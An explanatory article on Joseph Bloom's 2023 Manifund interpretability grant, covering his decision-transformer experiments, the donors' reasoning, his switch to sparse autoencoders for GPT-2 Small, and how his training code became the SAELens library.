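# Joseph Bloom's 2023 Manifund Grant for Interpretability Research and the SAELens Library

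## Deciding to fund the research in 2023

In 2023 Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, raised $51,400 on the funding website Manifund to study the inner workings of small AI models that imitate game-playing agents. Partway through, his two main donors agreed to let him switch to sparse autoencoders, small networks that break another network's internal activity into parts a person can understand. He released a set of them for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, along with his training code. That code grew into SAELens, an open-source library that is now widely used.

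### Interpretability and trajectory models

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. It multiplies by numbers called weights, which are set during training, and the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input are called activations. Nobody writes the weights by hand, so even the people who build a network usually cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what computations a network performs from its weights and activations. This matters for AI safety because a model could behave well in tests for reasons that would not hold elsewhere, and watching its behaviour would not reveal this. Much of the field's work remains undone. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), which has about thirty co-authors including Bloom, reviews what is left to do.

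A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "there is a wall ahead". Researchers usually think of a feature as a direction in the space of activations. If a layer's activations form a vector *x* and *d* is the direction for "wall ahead", the dot product *x · d* measures how strongly the feature is present. A layer can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions interfere only a little and few of them are active at once. Because of this, which is called superposition, there isn't a neuron for every feature, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

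Language models are transformers, which read a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector at each position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it. Components called attention heads move information between positions, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. Since each component adds its output to the stream, an analyst can often estimate how much each one contributed to a given answer.

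A trajectory model is a transformer trained on recorded sequences of states, actions and rewards, much as a language model is trained on text. It learns to predict the next step in the record without having to play the game itself, an approach known as offline reinforcement learning. Bloom worked with one kind, the decision transformer, which receives a number called the reward-to-go alongside each state. This number is how much reward the agent will still collect before the episode ends. It comes from the record during training, but afterwards the user chooses it. A high number makes the model play like a competent agent, and a low one like an agent that fails.

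### Bloom's work up to mid-2023

Bloom trained in computational biology and spent two years as a data scientist at a startup that studied proteins. In *Joseph Bloom on choosing AI alignment over bio*, an interview with his brother, he said he left partly because he thought it fairly likely that biology could produce global catastrophes but not human extinction. He retrained at ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineering Accelerator, and later led its career development programme. By mid-2023 he was one of two maintainers of TransformerLens, a popular open-source package for looking inside transformers, and already had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund.

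Bloom's research record on trajectory models consisted of two long blog posts. The first, *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, came out in early 2023 and grew from his final ARENA project, which Paul Colognese had suggested. Bloom trained a one-layer decision transformer on a small grid where an agent must reach a green square without hitting walls or moving obstacles. He then investigated which parts of the model produced which behaviour.

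One of his calculations gives the flavour of the work. The model saw each nearby square as a code for the object on it and a code for its colour. For the square directly in front of the agent, Bloom estimated how much the two codes pushed the model towards going forward as opposed to turning right:

contribution = 0.27 × object code − 0.742 × colour code

| Square ahead | Object code | Colour code | Push towards "forward" |
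| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

The model's first reading of the grid detected walls strongly and steered it weakly toward the goal, but did almost nothing to help it avoid obstacles. Obstacle avoidance came from one of the two attention heads. When Bloom replaced that head's output with its average value, a standard test called ablation, the model walked into obstacles even when he had asked for a high reward.

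The table also shows a mistake, which Bloom pointed out himself. The codes are arbitrary labels, but he had given them to the model as quantities, so an obstacle (6) was represented as three quarters of a goal (8). He described the analysis as a proof of concept and practice, not as rigorous evidence. A funder reading it would have learned that he could build a working experimental set-up quickly and was frank about its faults, but it was much weaker evidence that the method would scale.

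The second post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, appeared on 16 May 2023. It introduced MemoryDT, a three-layer model for a task in which the agent sees a ball or a key, walks down a corridor and must turn to the matching object at the end. Bloom trained it on 24,000 recorded episodes. A third of them came from an agent that solved the task well, and the rest came from the same agent choosing its actions more randomly. The model was called an "agent simulator" because it had to imitate both a good player and an erratic one.

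MemoryDT mostly followed a fixed routine, but in one of the four possible layouts, with a high reward-to-go, it turned round to look at the starting object again before choosing. When Bloom set the reward-to-go to zero in that same situation, it turned towards the wrong object 88% of the time. It evidently had the information needed to pick the wrong object, even though it seemed to need a second look when the reward-to-go was high. The post did not trace a circuit, or path of computation through the weights, that would explain this. Bloom called the work rushed and unfinished, and said he had wanted to publish it before a conference and a funding application.

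### Why study such small models?

Bloom based his case on the similarities between trajectory models and large language models. Both are transformers that learn by predicting what comes next, can be trained further after the first round, and need steering to be useful. Trajectory models can also handle more than one kind of input. But they are far smaller than large language models and normally output only an action.

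He found the part about goals most persuasive. An agent in a grid can fetch a key and open a door only if many decisions fit together, and the experimenter knows the task, so it is possible to ask what inside the model keeps those decisions consistent. That question is far harder to pose about a chatbot asked to start a business. Bloom hoped eventually to try what the alignment researcher John Wentworth had called "retargeting the search", which means finding where a model represents its goal and changing it. For MemoryDT he proposed some modest versions, such as making the model perform well whatever reward-to-go it received, or making it always look back before choosing. It would be easy to see whether either edit had worked, which is an attraction of small models.

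The weak point was the inference from models trained on grid tasks to language models. Bloom argued that most language models are also transformers, so some insight should carry over even if the exact circuits did not. He also wrote that he could be wrong about this and that the hypothesis was worth testing. In his first post, he had described his success as only weak evidence about more complicated decision transformers, let alone chatbots. When a reader remarked on how cleanly the behaviours separated into components, Bloom replied that he saw no strong reason to expect the same in larger models.

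### The plan and the money

The archived copy of the project's Manifund page has a later progress update instead of the original proposal, so readers have to piece the plan together from that update, the May post and the donors' comments. In the update, Bloom wrote that his main goal was to "help predict, detect and/or prevent AI misalignment", by which he meant AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend. He planned to study offline reinforcement-learning models as a "model organism" for language models, much as biologists study fruit flies. He would look for the algorithms the reinforcement-learning models ran and how they represented their surroundings.

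In the May post, Bloom said he intended to explain MemoryDT's behaviour mechanistically, then compare it with a model that had no reward-to-go, fine-tune such models with methods like those developers use on chatbots, and train a more general agent that could follow written instructions. This was a lot of work for one person and a collaborator. There is no record of what he expected might go wrong or how he divided the proposed budget, apart from his later mention of $10,000 a year for computing.

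The money came through regranting, a system in which donors give budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who make grants on their own judgement. Manifund launched its programme in 2023 with about $2 million to distribute over six months, including $1.5 million from one anonymous donor. The first 14 regrantors, all volunteers, had between $50,000 and $400,000 each. A regrantor typically talked to an applicant, committed the money on the website and published an explanation. Manifund's staff then checked that the grant was legitimate, legal and consistent with the organisation's mission before releasing the money to the recipient's account. They expected the process to take less than two weeks from the first conversation.

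Regranting is fast largely because it doesn't use a committee. Manifund's own check did not cover scientific merit, so a regrantor without technical training had to rely on other people's opinions or on proxies. Publishing the reasons for a grant at least let outsiders object, and in Bloom's case commenters ended up discussing whether he should be working alone.

Bloom's account shows eight donations: two of $25,000, and six of $790, $250, $200, $100, $50 and $10. They total $51,400, the amount he withdrew, and the two largest made up 97% of it. The order of the entries suggests that five of the small donors, who gave $1,150 between them, committed before the two large donors. Marcus Abramovitch, a regrantor, gave one of the $25,000 donations. Bloom and Abramovitch refer to the other $25,000 donor in their comments only as Dylan.

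### Abramovitch's reasons

Abramovitch was a managing partner at a crypto hedge fund and a former professional poker player and chemistry PhD student. He listed six points in favour of the grant.

Abramovitch listed Neel Nanda's opinion first. Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, had made Bloom his top choice in the Nonlinear Network, a shared pool of applications for AI safety funders, and said that many people wanted to hire Bloom. This was probably the most informative item on the list, because Nanda could judge technical work that Abramovitch, a donor from outside the field, largely could not assess himself.

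Bloom also officially maintained TransformerLens, which Abramovitch called the top package in the field. Other researchers depended on that code, so the role was good evidence of engineering skill and reliability. But this evidence partly overlapped with Nanda's endorsement, so a funder who treated the two as independent would have counted some of the same judgement twice. Bloom's first post thanked Nanda for TransformerLens and for endorsing an early description of the decision-transformer project. That early endorsement had helped persuade Bloom to start the project.

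Abramovitch also noted that Bloom taught at ARENA. Bloom wrote in his own profile that he led the career development programme there, which suggests that people trusted him with students but is little evidence of the quality of his research. Abramovitch also thought Bloom's two posts were really good. The posts were the only item that a sceptical reader could inspect directly.

Fifth, Abramovitch said that Anthropic, an AI company with its own interpretability team, had listed Bloom's work in a May 2023 update. A listing shows that specialists had noticed the work, but it falls well short of a review. Last, Abramovitch called the new project a natural progression from decision transformers.

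Most of this was evidence about Bloom rather than the project. Nanda's recommendation, the maintainer's role and the teaching would have supported almost any interpretability project he proposed. The posts and the Anthropic mention were evidence about both, because they showed that Bloom was a capable researcher and that his line of work had produced initial results. Only the remark about natural progression was specifically about the project, and it showed that the project followed from earlier work but not that it was important. Abramovitch did not argue that findings from gridworld models would transfer to language models, although the value of the original plan depended heavily on that.

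This was consistent with how Abramovitch gave money. His profile describes smart people with the right values and incentives as a better bet than a good starting idea. In a write-up for another of his early grants, on steering AI models, he called it "far more of a bet on the people than on the project". A grant made on this basis can still succeed if the recipient changes topic, but it also makes it harder for the donor to notice that the original topic was a bad choice.

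Abramovitch thought the work deserved full funding, "at least to $110,000", but his own budget limited how much he could give. He had started with $50,000 and put $15,000 into the steering project, so giving Bloom $25,000 left him about $10,000. He said that $50,000 would ideally put Bloom at ease for six months, by which time Bloom expected to have enough results to justify more. With the second large donation, Bloom had roughly those six months of support, and a little under half of what Abramovitch considered full funding.

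### Should Bloom have joined an organisation?

Abramovitch's one reservation was that Bloom might be young and might get better mentorship if an alignment team hired him. The first point in Bloom's favour strengthened this concern, because if many people wanted to hire him, his alternative to the grant could have been a salaried research job with experienced colleagues. The donors would then have been paying for the difference between that job and independent work.

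Bloom replied in the comments that he was no longer working entirely alone. Jay Bailey, a former senior software engineer who had been through SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, had funding to work on the same agenda and had started helping him. Bloom was also discussing other collaborations and hoped to work part-time from a London AI safety office, if one opened. He agreed that mentorship was useful and planned to look for a mentor, and meanwhile regularly discussed his work with alignment researchers. He wrote that at least one respected researcher had told him he might be learning more this way than he would at an organisation, though he added, "I know Neel disagrees."

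Nanda's judgement was the leading reason for the grant, so it matters that he leaned against Bloom working independently. Bloom's answer also didn't resolve the main concern, the lack of a senior supervisor, since Bailey was a collaborator and Bloom had not yet found a mentor. Bloom argued that mentors are scarce, so the field may do better if people who can manage without one leave the places to others. He treated this as an open question, and was considering a small collaboration with an organisation that might prove him wrong.

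A job was also less available to Bloom than it had looked. He later wrote that he had recently interviewed at DeepMind and that the company had decided not to proceed. Others may still have wanted to hire him, but the rejection ruled out an obvious employer. He had also heard that he would probably have worked on language models at DeepMind, in which case the trajectory-model research would have lost its main author.

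Abramovitch wrote that Bloom's record and endorsements meant he had "earned the right to go the direction he thinks is best". Abramovitch could imagine an organisation that formally employed independent researchers and helped them raise money, but he would still rather directly fund someone doing good work. Shortly after funding Bloom, however, he gave $9,999 to Apollo Research, a new AI safety organisation, and wrote that, "with rare exceptions", donors should be wary of funding people outside such organisations until the organisations had all the money they needed.

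## Following the work and agreeing to a new plan

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* dates Abramovitch's donation to July 2023. Bloom and Bailey spent the first three months of the grant on MemoryDT, the model that had to remember a ball or a key and turn to the matching object at the end of a corridor. They tried to trace its circuits, as Bloom had planned in May, and got several negative results.

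Bloom later explained these failures in a progress update on Manifund. One cause was that MemoryDT spread its processing over many components, which makes circuits hard to map. The other, which interested him more, was that he had picked up some mistaken intuitions from earlier research about when superposition occurs. MemoryDT receives each observation as a vector of 256 numbers, and the task involves only a few important concepts. There seemed to be plenty of room for each concept to have its own direction, but the concepts still overlapped heavily. Bloom did not say which techniques he and Bailey had tried or what each had produced, so other researchers could learn little from the failures.

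### Changing what MemoryDT detects

They had more success with the narrower problem of how the model represents what it has seen. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (Bloom and Bailey, 2023) calls the ball or key at the start the "instruction" because it determines which way the agent should turn. Swapping one for the other always reverses the correct turn, so if researchers could find and alter the model's representation of the instruction, the agent should turn the other way.

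MemoryDT has a separate learned vector for each object at each position in the agent's view, and it adds up the vectors for whatever is present. This avoided the arbitrary number codes of Bloom's first model. But no single vector represents "the instruction is a key", because the agent can see the starting object from several places, and the object appears at a different position in its view from each one. The model had to learn that these sightings all mean the same thing.

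Bloom and Bailey grouped the vectors by similarity. Some groups contained the vectors for keys, or for balls, at the various positions where the agent might see the instruction. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The main direction accounted for about 60% of the variation and separated keys from balls wherever they appeared. They treated this direction as a candidate for an instruction feature.

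A direction can separate two groups of vectors without influencing the model's behaviour, so they tested this one by trying to trick the model. If the agent had started next to a key, they left the key in place and added two balls at other positions where an instruction could appear, creating a scene that was not in the training data. If the feature worked as they thought, the balls would outweigh the key and the model would turn as it would for a ball.

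They measured the outcome with *D*, the difference between the model's scores for turning left and turning right:

share of effect = (*D* with decoys − original *D*) / (*D* with the instruction swapped − original *D*)

A value of 0 means the decoys had no effect, and 1 means they worked as well as actually swapping the objects. Most of Bloom and Bailey's results were around 0.80 to 0.90, and the best was 0.92, so they slightly overstated the effect when they described the decoys in their summary as working "as effectively as" a real swap. The theory also implied that a single decoy would have about half the effect of the pair, but this was roughly true only about half the time. In one case, a decoy at one position produced 43% of the pair's effect and a decoy at the other produced 3%.

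Bloom and Bailey then altered the feature directly, by changing how far the observation's vector pointed along the instruction direction. The turning scores changed much as they had with the decoys, which is good evidence that the decoys acted through this feature. The decoys also worked on a variant of MemoryDT trained on the same data. But with one arrangement of the target objects and a high reward-to-go, reversing the feature did not reverse the turn. Bloom and Bailey left the explanation for future work.

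This is a solid result about a small model. Bloom later described it as manipulating a "goal representation", which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The direction was in the vectors that encode what the agent sees, before any attention head or MLP has processed them. Bloom and Bailey had changed which object the model detected, but they still treated the circuits that turn this into a decision as a black box. Most of the analysis was presumably Bloom's, since Bailey, on his website's *Research* page, described his own part as engineering, visualisation and clarifying concepts.

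The first reader to comment, Charlie Steiner, called it a cool project but was unsure whether such a toy model was interesting for alignment. Bloom answered that MemoryDT had over a million parameters and resembled a language model in architecture and training. He also argued that it would help to understand some simple models very well before moving to larger ones. But in the same reply, he wrote that finding features in large language models with sparse autoencoders seemed "highly tractable", which would reduce the need to study a small model in their place.

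### Deleting letters in GPT-J

Bloom next applied what he had learned to GPT-J, an openly available language model. *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings* (Watkins and Bloom, 2023) investigates how the model can spell. GPT-J receives a word such as "hatred" as a single token, without its letters, yet it can often spell such words correctly. Spelling is convenient to study because people already know the right answer.

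Their main tool was the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to find out what information is there. A probe for the letter H calculates

score = *w · x* + *b*

where *x* is the token's vector, which has 4,096 numbers in GPT-J, and *w* and *b* come from training the probe. A positive score means "yes". Since *w* is also a direction in the same space as *x*, it is a candidate feature, much like the instruction direction in MemoryDT.

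Watkins and Bloom first trained 26 linear probes, one for each letter of the alphabet, to detect whether a token contained that letter. Other researchers had already done this with more complex, nonlinear probes, whose F1 scores ranged from about 0.83 to 0.94. F1 measures accuracy by penalising both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The linear probes came surprisingly close to these scores, and a set of probes for a token's first letter did even better.

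Watkins and Bloom correctly identified the first letter of 98.7% of 46,893 tokens by choosing the first-letter direction closest to each token's vector. GPT-J itself gave the correct letter for about 96.7% of a large sample when they gave it two worked examples. They calculated the probe scores on the full set of tokens, including those used for training, so the scores do not show how well the probes would handle new words. Watkins and Bloom were more concerned with whether GPT-J actually used these directions, and they had to change the vectors to find out.

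For each token, they subtracted *k* times the part of its vector that lay along its first-letter direction. A *k* of 1 removes that part, and a *k* of 2 reverses it. They then asked GPT-J for the first letter again.

| *k* | Change to the vector | Tokens GPT-J got wrong | First letter it gave for "hatred" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | about 3.3% | H |
| 1 | Direction removed | about 5.5% | H |
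| 2 | Direction reversed | 25.2% | A |

Removing the direction had hardly any effect, and even reversing it left GPT-J correct about three quarters of the time. Stronger pushes changed the answer for most words, but the strength needed varied a lot. For "administration" the answer changed from A to D when *k* reached 11, while for "contact" it was still C at 29, the highest value tested.

In one case where the method worked, Watkins and Bloom could hide the first letter of "hatred" from GPT-J over a range of *k* values without damaging the word's meaning. With *k* at 2, GPT-J gave the first letter as A but still defined the word as "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility toward someone or something". The definition stayed the same up to 10, became circular at 20, and at 40 was "a person who is not a member of a particular group".

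Surprisingly, the wrong answer was often another letter from the same word. In a sample of 1,052 tokens, when GPT-J's answer first changed, it moved to the second letter about 42% of the time, the third 24% and the fourth 11%. It moved to a letter that was not in the word only 14% of the time. A likely reason is that a token's vector usually points slightly away from all 26 first-letter directions except the correct one, but the directions for the word's later letters are often among the closest of the rest. Pushing the vector away from the correct direction therefore tends to leave one of those as the closest. That cannot be the whole mechanism, because GPT-J kept answering correctly after pushes about four times as large as those that made the closest-direction method fail, so it must have had other information about the first letter.

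Adding a letter was easier to control than deleting one. In 300 trials, they added the direction for a randomly chosen letter, and GPT-J gave it as the first letter 94% of the time. The rate rose to 98% after they corrected for differences in the probes' lengths. Doubling the strength of the added direction brought the rate close to 100% but often ruined the definitions.

Bloom concluded from the deletion experiment that even when researchers have identified a concept inside a model, predicting what will happen when they manipulate it may be another significant challenge. That matters for any plan to make AI safer by editing a model's goals, including his original one.

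Only part of the credit for this result belongs to the Manifund grant. Watkins was the main author, Bloom suggested much of the direction, and the Long-Term Future Fund supported both. A later post, *Mapping the semantic void*, discussed the first-letter result as part of a wider exploration of GPT-J's vectors.

### Bloom's own assessment

The progress update has no date, but it was probably written in January 2024. Bloom mentioned work he expected to do for "most of this year", and on his profile the update comes just before his announcement of the sparse autoencoders he released that February. He had been working on them for two months when he wrote the update, which puts the change of plan in about November 2023, around the time of the spelling post.

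Bloom said the first phase of research had gone more slowly than he expected, and that other people's recent progress might have made some of it redundant. Neither post had been particularly popular on LessWrong, where he published them, which he thought was reasonable given how much else had come out. The MemoryDT post has a score of 31. Some researchers gave him positive feedback but also suggested that the slow progress was a sign he should change direction. He did not feel he could claim to have "moved the needle" much on alignment or interpretability.

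He attributed this partly to the original plan, which had relied heavily on language models being harder to interpret than they turned out to be. A small trajectory model would have been a valuable substitute if researchers could make little sense of language models directly, but it lost much of its purpose once they could find understandable features in language models themselves. He still thought that he had developed significantly as a researcher and that his code and findings might prove useful later.

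A donor had reason to take this assessment seriously, because Bloom was still asking for help with computing costs and had an incentive to make the first phase look better than he did. The assessment also matched his two published posts, which contained careful experiments but did not explain how a model reached a decision, which had been the aim in May.

### From algorithms to ontology

Bloom divided understanding a network into two tasks. Algorithm identification means working out the steps by which the network turns inputs into outputs, and includes tracing circuits. Ontology identification means working out which concepts the network uses to represent the world and how its internal variables correspond to things outside it. His failed circuit work fell under algorithm identification, while the instruction feature and the letter directions fell under ontology identification.

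In at least some cases, researchers have to identify a network's concepts, or ontology, before they can explain its behavior. They can only give an explanation such as "turn left if the instruction is a key and the key is on the left" after finding what represents "the instruction is a key" in the network. Bloom similarly thought that reasoning well about a network's goals required knowing its concepts first.

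His methods for finding concepts were also unlikely to scale. In MemoryDT, he and Bailey could interpret groups of vectors because they knew the task and could see where an agent would be standing when it saw each object. In GPT-J, Watkins had 26 letters to train probes for, but nobody has a list of everything a language model represents. A sparse autoencoder does not require one, because it learns a large dictionary of features from the network's activations, and people work out afterwards what each feature means.

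In their post, Bloom and Bailey had already written that their grouping method would probably be insufficient for a language model and that sparse autoencoders might do better. Watkins and Bloom had also written in their post that they hoped to use sparse autoencoders to understand the letter directions, or even to replace the probes. The new plan therefore changed the model and method but continued the part of Bloom's research that had worked.

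### How the plan changed

Bloom asked Abramovitch and Dylan, his two main donors, whether he could switch to sparse autoencoders and language models, and they agreed. He also checked with Nanda, who supported the change. He did not mention asking the six smaller donors, and his public updates first reported the switch about two months after it happened.

He then joined the MATS programme (formerly SERI MATS), where Nanda supervised him. Bloom lists himself as an alumnus of its 5.0 cohort. This gave him the senior mentor he had lacked when Abramovitch raised the issue in 2023. Nanda also expected the people he mentored to publish academic papers, a more demanding standard than blog posts. But Nanda had now recommended Bloom, supported his new direction and become his supervisor, so the donors were relying heavily on one person's judgement, although he was unusually well qualified to judge.

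The update set out two questions for the new research. The first was whether sparse autoencoders capture all the information they should. Bloom compared this to sequencing an organism's DNA and replacing it with a printed copy, which the organism should survive. But replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction made the model perform worse. The second question was whether the method systematically misrepresents anything. It favours explanations in which few features are active at once, and the concepts a network uses might not fit that pattern.

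The new plan also needed more computing power. Bloom estimated that training one autoencoder on GPT-2 Small could take 12 hours at $3 an hour, so a set of twelve would cost a little over $400. Experiments with different settings or larger models would add to this. He thought he might need two to five times his earlier budget of $10,000 a year, or $20,000 to $50,000. He did not ask the donors for that sum, and said he would mildly prefer access to a computing cluster over being responsible for a lot more money. He already had a Lightspeed grant for another six months of work.

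### What the donors could see

When Bloom asked to change plans, the donors could see one finished study of MemoryDT, failed attempts to trace its circuits, and a spelling project that was finished or nearly finished. They also had outside advice that the pace was a problem and a plausible explanation of why the original topic had become less valuable. Bloom had not yet shown them a successful set of autoencoders, so they still had to rely on their confidence in him.

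There are good reasons to be careful about such requests. A researcher who moves to whatever has recently become exciting may leave projects unfinished, and a popular topic may have less need of one more person. Bloom's switch did leave work unfinished. He and Bailey had planned to trace how MemoryDT used the instruction feature, explain the cases where reversing it failed, and study how the model handled reward-to-go. The more ambitious parts of the May plan, such as training an agent that could follow written instructions, were even further from completion.

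Holding Bloom to his proposal would mainly have produced more detail about a model whose importance he now doubted. It would also have delayed his work on sparse autoencoders when the method was new and he already had the skills to build tools for it. By the time he reported the change publicly, he had written his own training library and used it on several models, mainly GPT-2 Small.

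## What was built: sparse autoencoders and SAELens

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The library Bloom had written trains sparse autoencoders, or SAEs. An SAE describes one of a language model's activation vectors as a short list of features, then tries to rebuild the vector from that list. The first half, the encoder, calculates

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

where x is the activation, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small's residual stream. The SAE first subtracts b_dec, a learned vector that serves as a common starting point for all activations. The matrix W_enc has a row for each feature, and the dot product of that row with the remainder gives the feature a score, much as a linear probe does. Adding b_enc raises or lowers each score. ReLU then replaces negative scores with zero, which leaves f as a list of feature strengths, most of them zero.

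The second half, the decoder, calculates

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

W_dec has a column for each feature, which is that feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength, adds up the results and puts b_dec back. Training adjusts both matrices and both b vectors to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries in f)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the SAE for using features, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses. Without this penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features for every activation, with little reason to expect any one of them to match a concept a person would recognise.

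To see the trade-off, suppose activations have only two numbers and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder's rows equal these directions, and b_dec is zero. For the activation (3, 0.4), the three dot products are 3, 0.4 and −2.12. The table compares an encoder that leaves them unchanged with one that subtracts 0.5 from each.

| b_enc | f | x̂ | Squared error | Sum of f | Loss if λ = 0.1 | Loss if λ = 1 |
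| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (3, 0.4, 0) | (3, 0.4) | 0 | 3.4 | 0.34 | 3.40 |
| −0.5 | (2.5, 0, 0) | (2.5, 0) | 0.41 | 2.5 | 0.66 | 2.91 |

With λ at 0.1, the exact reconstruction has the lower loss. With λ at 1, the SAE gets a lower loss by dropping the faint second feature, but it also underestimates the strong feature, at 2.5 instead of 3. Later types of SAE try to avoid this underestimation.

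### The GPT-2 Small release

On 2 February 2024, Bloom released twelve SAEs in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, one for the residual stream just before each of GPT-2 Small's layers. Each SAE had 24,576 features, 32 for each dimension of the stream. Bloom trained them on 300 million tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, in passages of 128 tokens. He chose the model because interpretability researchers had already studied it extensively, and the residual stream because it contains the combined output of all the earlier layers.

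He judged the SAEs partly by substituting their reconstructions for the real activations, one layer at a time, and measuring how well GPT-2 then predicted the next token. These are his results for four of the twelve:

| Layer | Variance explained | Average features active per token | Features that ever fired | GPT-2's loss with the reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.2% | 12 | 80% | 3.32 |
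| 4 | 95.8% | 33 | 98% | 3.44 |
| 8 | 92.6% | 65 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 11 | 93.3% | 59 | 100% | 3.57 |

GPT-2's normal loss is about 3.3, and lower is better. At layer 11, the worst case, loss rose by roughly 0.27, so the model gave the correct next token about 24% less probability on average. At layer 8 the reduction was about 14%. The SAEs kept most of the model's ability while using well under 1% of their features for each token.

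Many of the features were easy to recognise. One in layer 2 made the first names of presidents more likely, one in layer 5 responded to thanks and apologies, and one in layer 10 responded to violence and conflict. Bloom picked these examples by hand, so they do not show what share of the features made sense.

Readers questioned the results almost at once. One pointed out that a loss increase of 0.3 was roughly the difference between Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters. Another replied that the two losses were not directly comparable because they came from different text and different tokens, but thought the damage was probably of that order. Bloom agreed that he should have called the reconstructions good only compared with his previous ones. He had not tried inserting several SAEs at once, which might have made the errors add up.

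Another reader tested the layer 1 SAE and got a loss of about 6, where Bloom had reported 3.33. Several days of comparing code showed that Bloom had tested the SAEs only on passages of 128 tokens, the length he had trained them on. The reader had used longer passages, on which the SAEs quickly broke down, and could reproduce Bloom's results after limiting the length to 128. The published numbers were correct, but anyone who used the SAEs on ordinary documents could have got nonsense without knowing why. Bloom said he would try training on longer passages.

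### The bug and the training advice

Bloom's post was also a guide to training SAEs, which still relied partly on skill and judgment. The main difficulty was avoiding two kinds of useless feature. Dead features never fire and waste capacity. Dense features fire on more than about one token in 100. They improve the reconstruction but rarely mean anything to a person, and they had made some of Bloom's earlier SAEs look better than they were. He recommended plotting how often each feature fires and checking that most fire on between one token in 100,000 and one in 1,000.

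He credited three techniques for his progress:

- Ghost gradients, a method from Anthropic, add a term to the loss that pushes dead features towards the part of the activation that the SAE is failing to rebuild.
- A learning-rate warm-up starts training with small adjustments, which kills fewer features early on. Arthur Conmy, who mentored Bloom alongside Nanda, had found that this helped.
- Setting b_dec at the start to the geometric median of the activations, a kind of central point, seemed to prevent dense features.

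Within a day, someone noticed that Bloom had implemented ghost gradients incorrectly. The method uses the exponential of a dead feature's raw score, but his code applied ReLU first. A dead feature's score is negative, so ReLU turned it into 0 and the exponential was always 1. As a result, the encoder got no information about how to bring the feature back.

Bloom disclosed the error at the top of the post, ran new experiments and corrected his explanation. The SAEs were still good, but the later layers had few dead features mainly because he had halved the size of the dictionary. He had made that change after he thought ghost gradients were working, and the smaller dictionary hid the bug.

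On Manifund, Bloom called these the highest-quality and best-documented SAEs published since Anthropic's paper on the method. He made this claim in early 2024, when few SAEs were public, and his post compared them only with his own earlier ones. The claim about documentation was easier to check because he had shared the weights, training code, training curves and pages of examples for thousands of features.

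### What the training cost

The estimate in Bloom's progress update was $432 for a full set of 12 SAEs, at 12 hours each and $3 an hour. By the time of the release, each SAE took about 3 hours. The week before, one with 50,000 features had taken 20 hours on a billion tokens. Bloom had since halved the number of features and cut the tokens by 70%, which reduces the work by a factor of about 6.7 and would account for the whole drop from 20 hours to 3. At $3 an hour, the twelve new SAEs would have cost $108. He also estimated that the earlier 20-hour run might cost $10 on a cheaper graphics processor, and at that rate the set would have cost $18.

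The finished SAEs therefore accounted for a very small part of the $51,400 grant. Most computing goes into unpublished work, such as trying different values of λ, finding bugs and studying the features afterwards. Bloom's original estimate of $10,000 a year for computing would have paid for about 23 full sets of SAEs, yet he had warned that it might be far too small.

### From Bloom's code to SAELens

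Bloom built his library on several existing open-source projects. When he released it with the SAEs, he described the codebase as "pretty crazy right now" and told users that they could mostly ignore it once they had loaded an SAE. He worked with others to turn it into something that other researchers could rely on. David Chanin, a doctoral student at University College London, contributed the change that made it an installable package called sae_lens with automatic releases, according to a copy of the early changelog kept by Safety, a software security company. The first packaged version came out around April 2024. An early description on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, lists Bloom and Chanin as maintainers.

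Curt Tigges and Anthony Duong later joined them, and the library's official citation lists all four. Bloom, Tigges and Johnny Lin, the creator of the website Neuronpedia, worked together as Decode Research, an organisation that builds tools for interpretability researchers. The code eventually moved from Bloom's personal GitHub account to Decode Research's.

Decode Research's *SAELens* documentation describes three main uses. The first is loading an SAE that someone else has trained. A user gives the name of a published set and a location in the model, such as layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, and the library downloads the SAE. The SAE can then convert any activation from that location into a list of features and back. The user can also change a feature's strength before converting the list back, and see how the model's output changes.

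The second is training a new SAE. The user specifies the model, the location within it, the training text, the number of features and the penalty, and the library collects the activations and runs the training. The third is analysis, and tutorials cover how to find what activates a feature and which words the feature makes more likely. SAELens is most closely integrated with TransformerLens, the package Bloom had helped maintain, but its SAEs accept activations from any model written in PyTorch, the standard framework for this kind of research.

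Version 6, released on 14 July 2025 according to piwheels' *sae-lens* page, was a major redesign. It gave each type of SAE its own code and settings, made new types easier to add, and separated the training code from language models so that people could also train SAEs on image models. Users had to rewrite some existing code. The SAELens migration guide explains that the number of options had become confusing and that the best ways to train SAEs had changed rapidly. The maintainers removed options including ghost gradients and the choice of starting point for b_dec, which now always begins at zero. This dropped two of the three techniques Bloom had recommended in February 2024.

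According to the guide, most users probably load existing SAEs rather than train their own. The library's main benefit for them is that SAEs from many different groups work the same way.

By 2026 Chanin was leading the development of SAELens. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) lists several types of SAE that the library now supports. One is the Matryoshka SAE, which is trained to reconstruct each activation using only the first part of its dictionary, then a larger part, and so on. This encourages it to put general concepts first and specific ones later.

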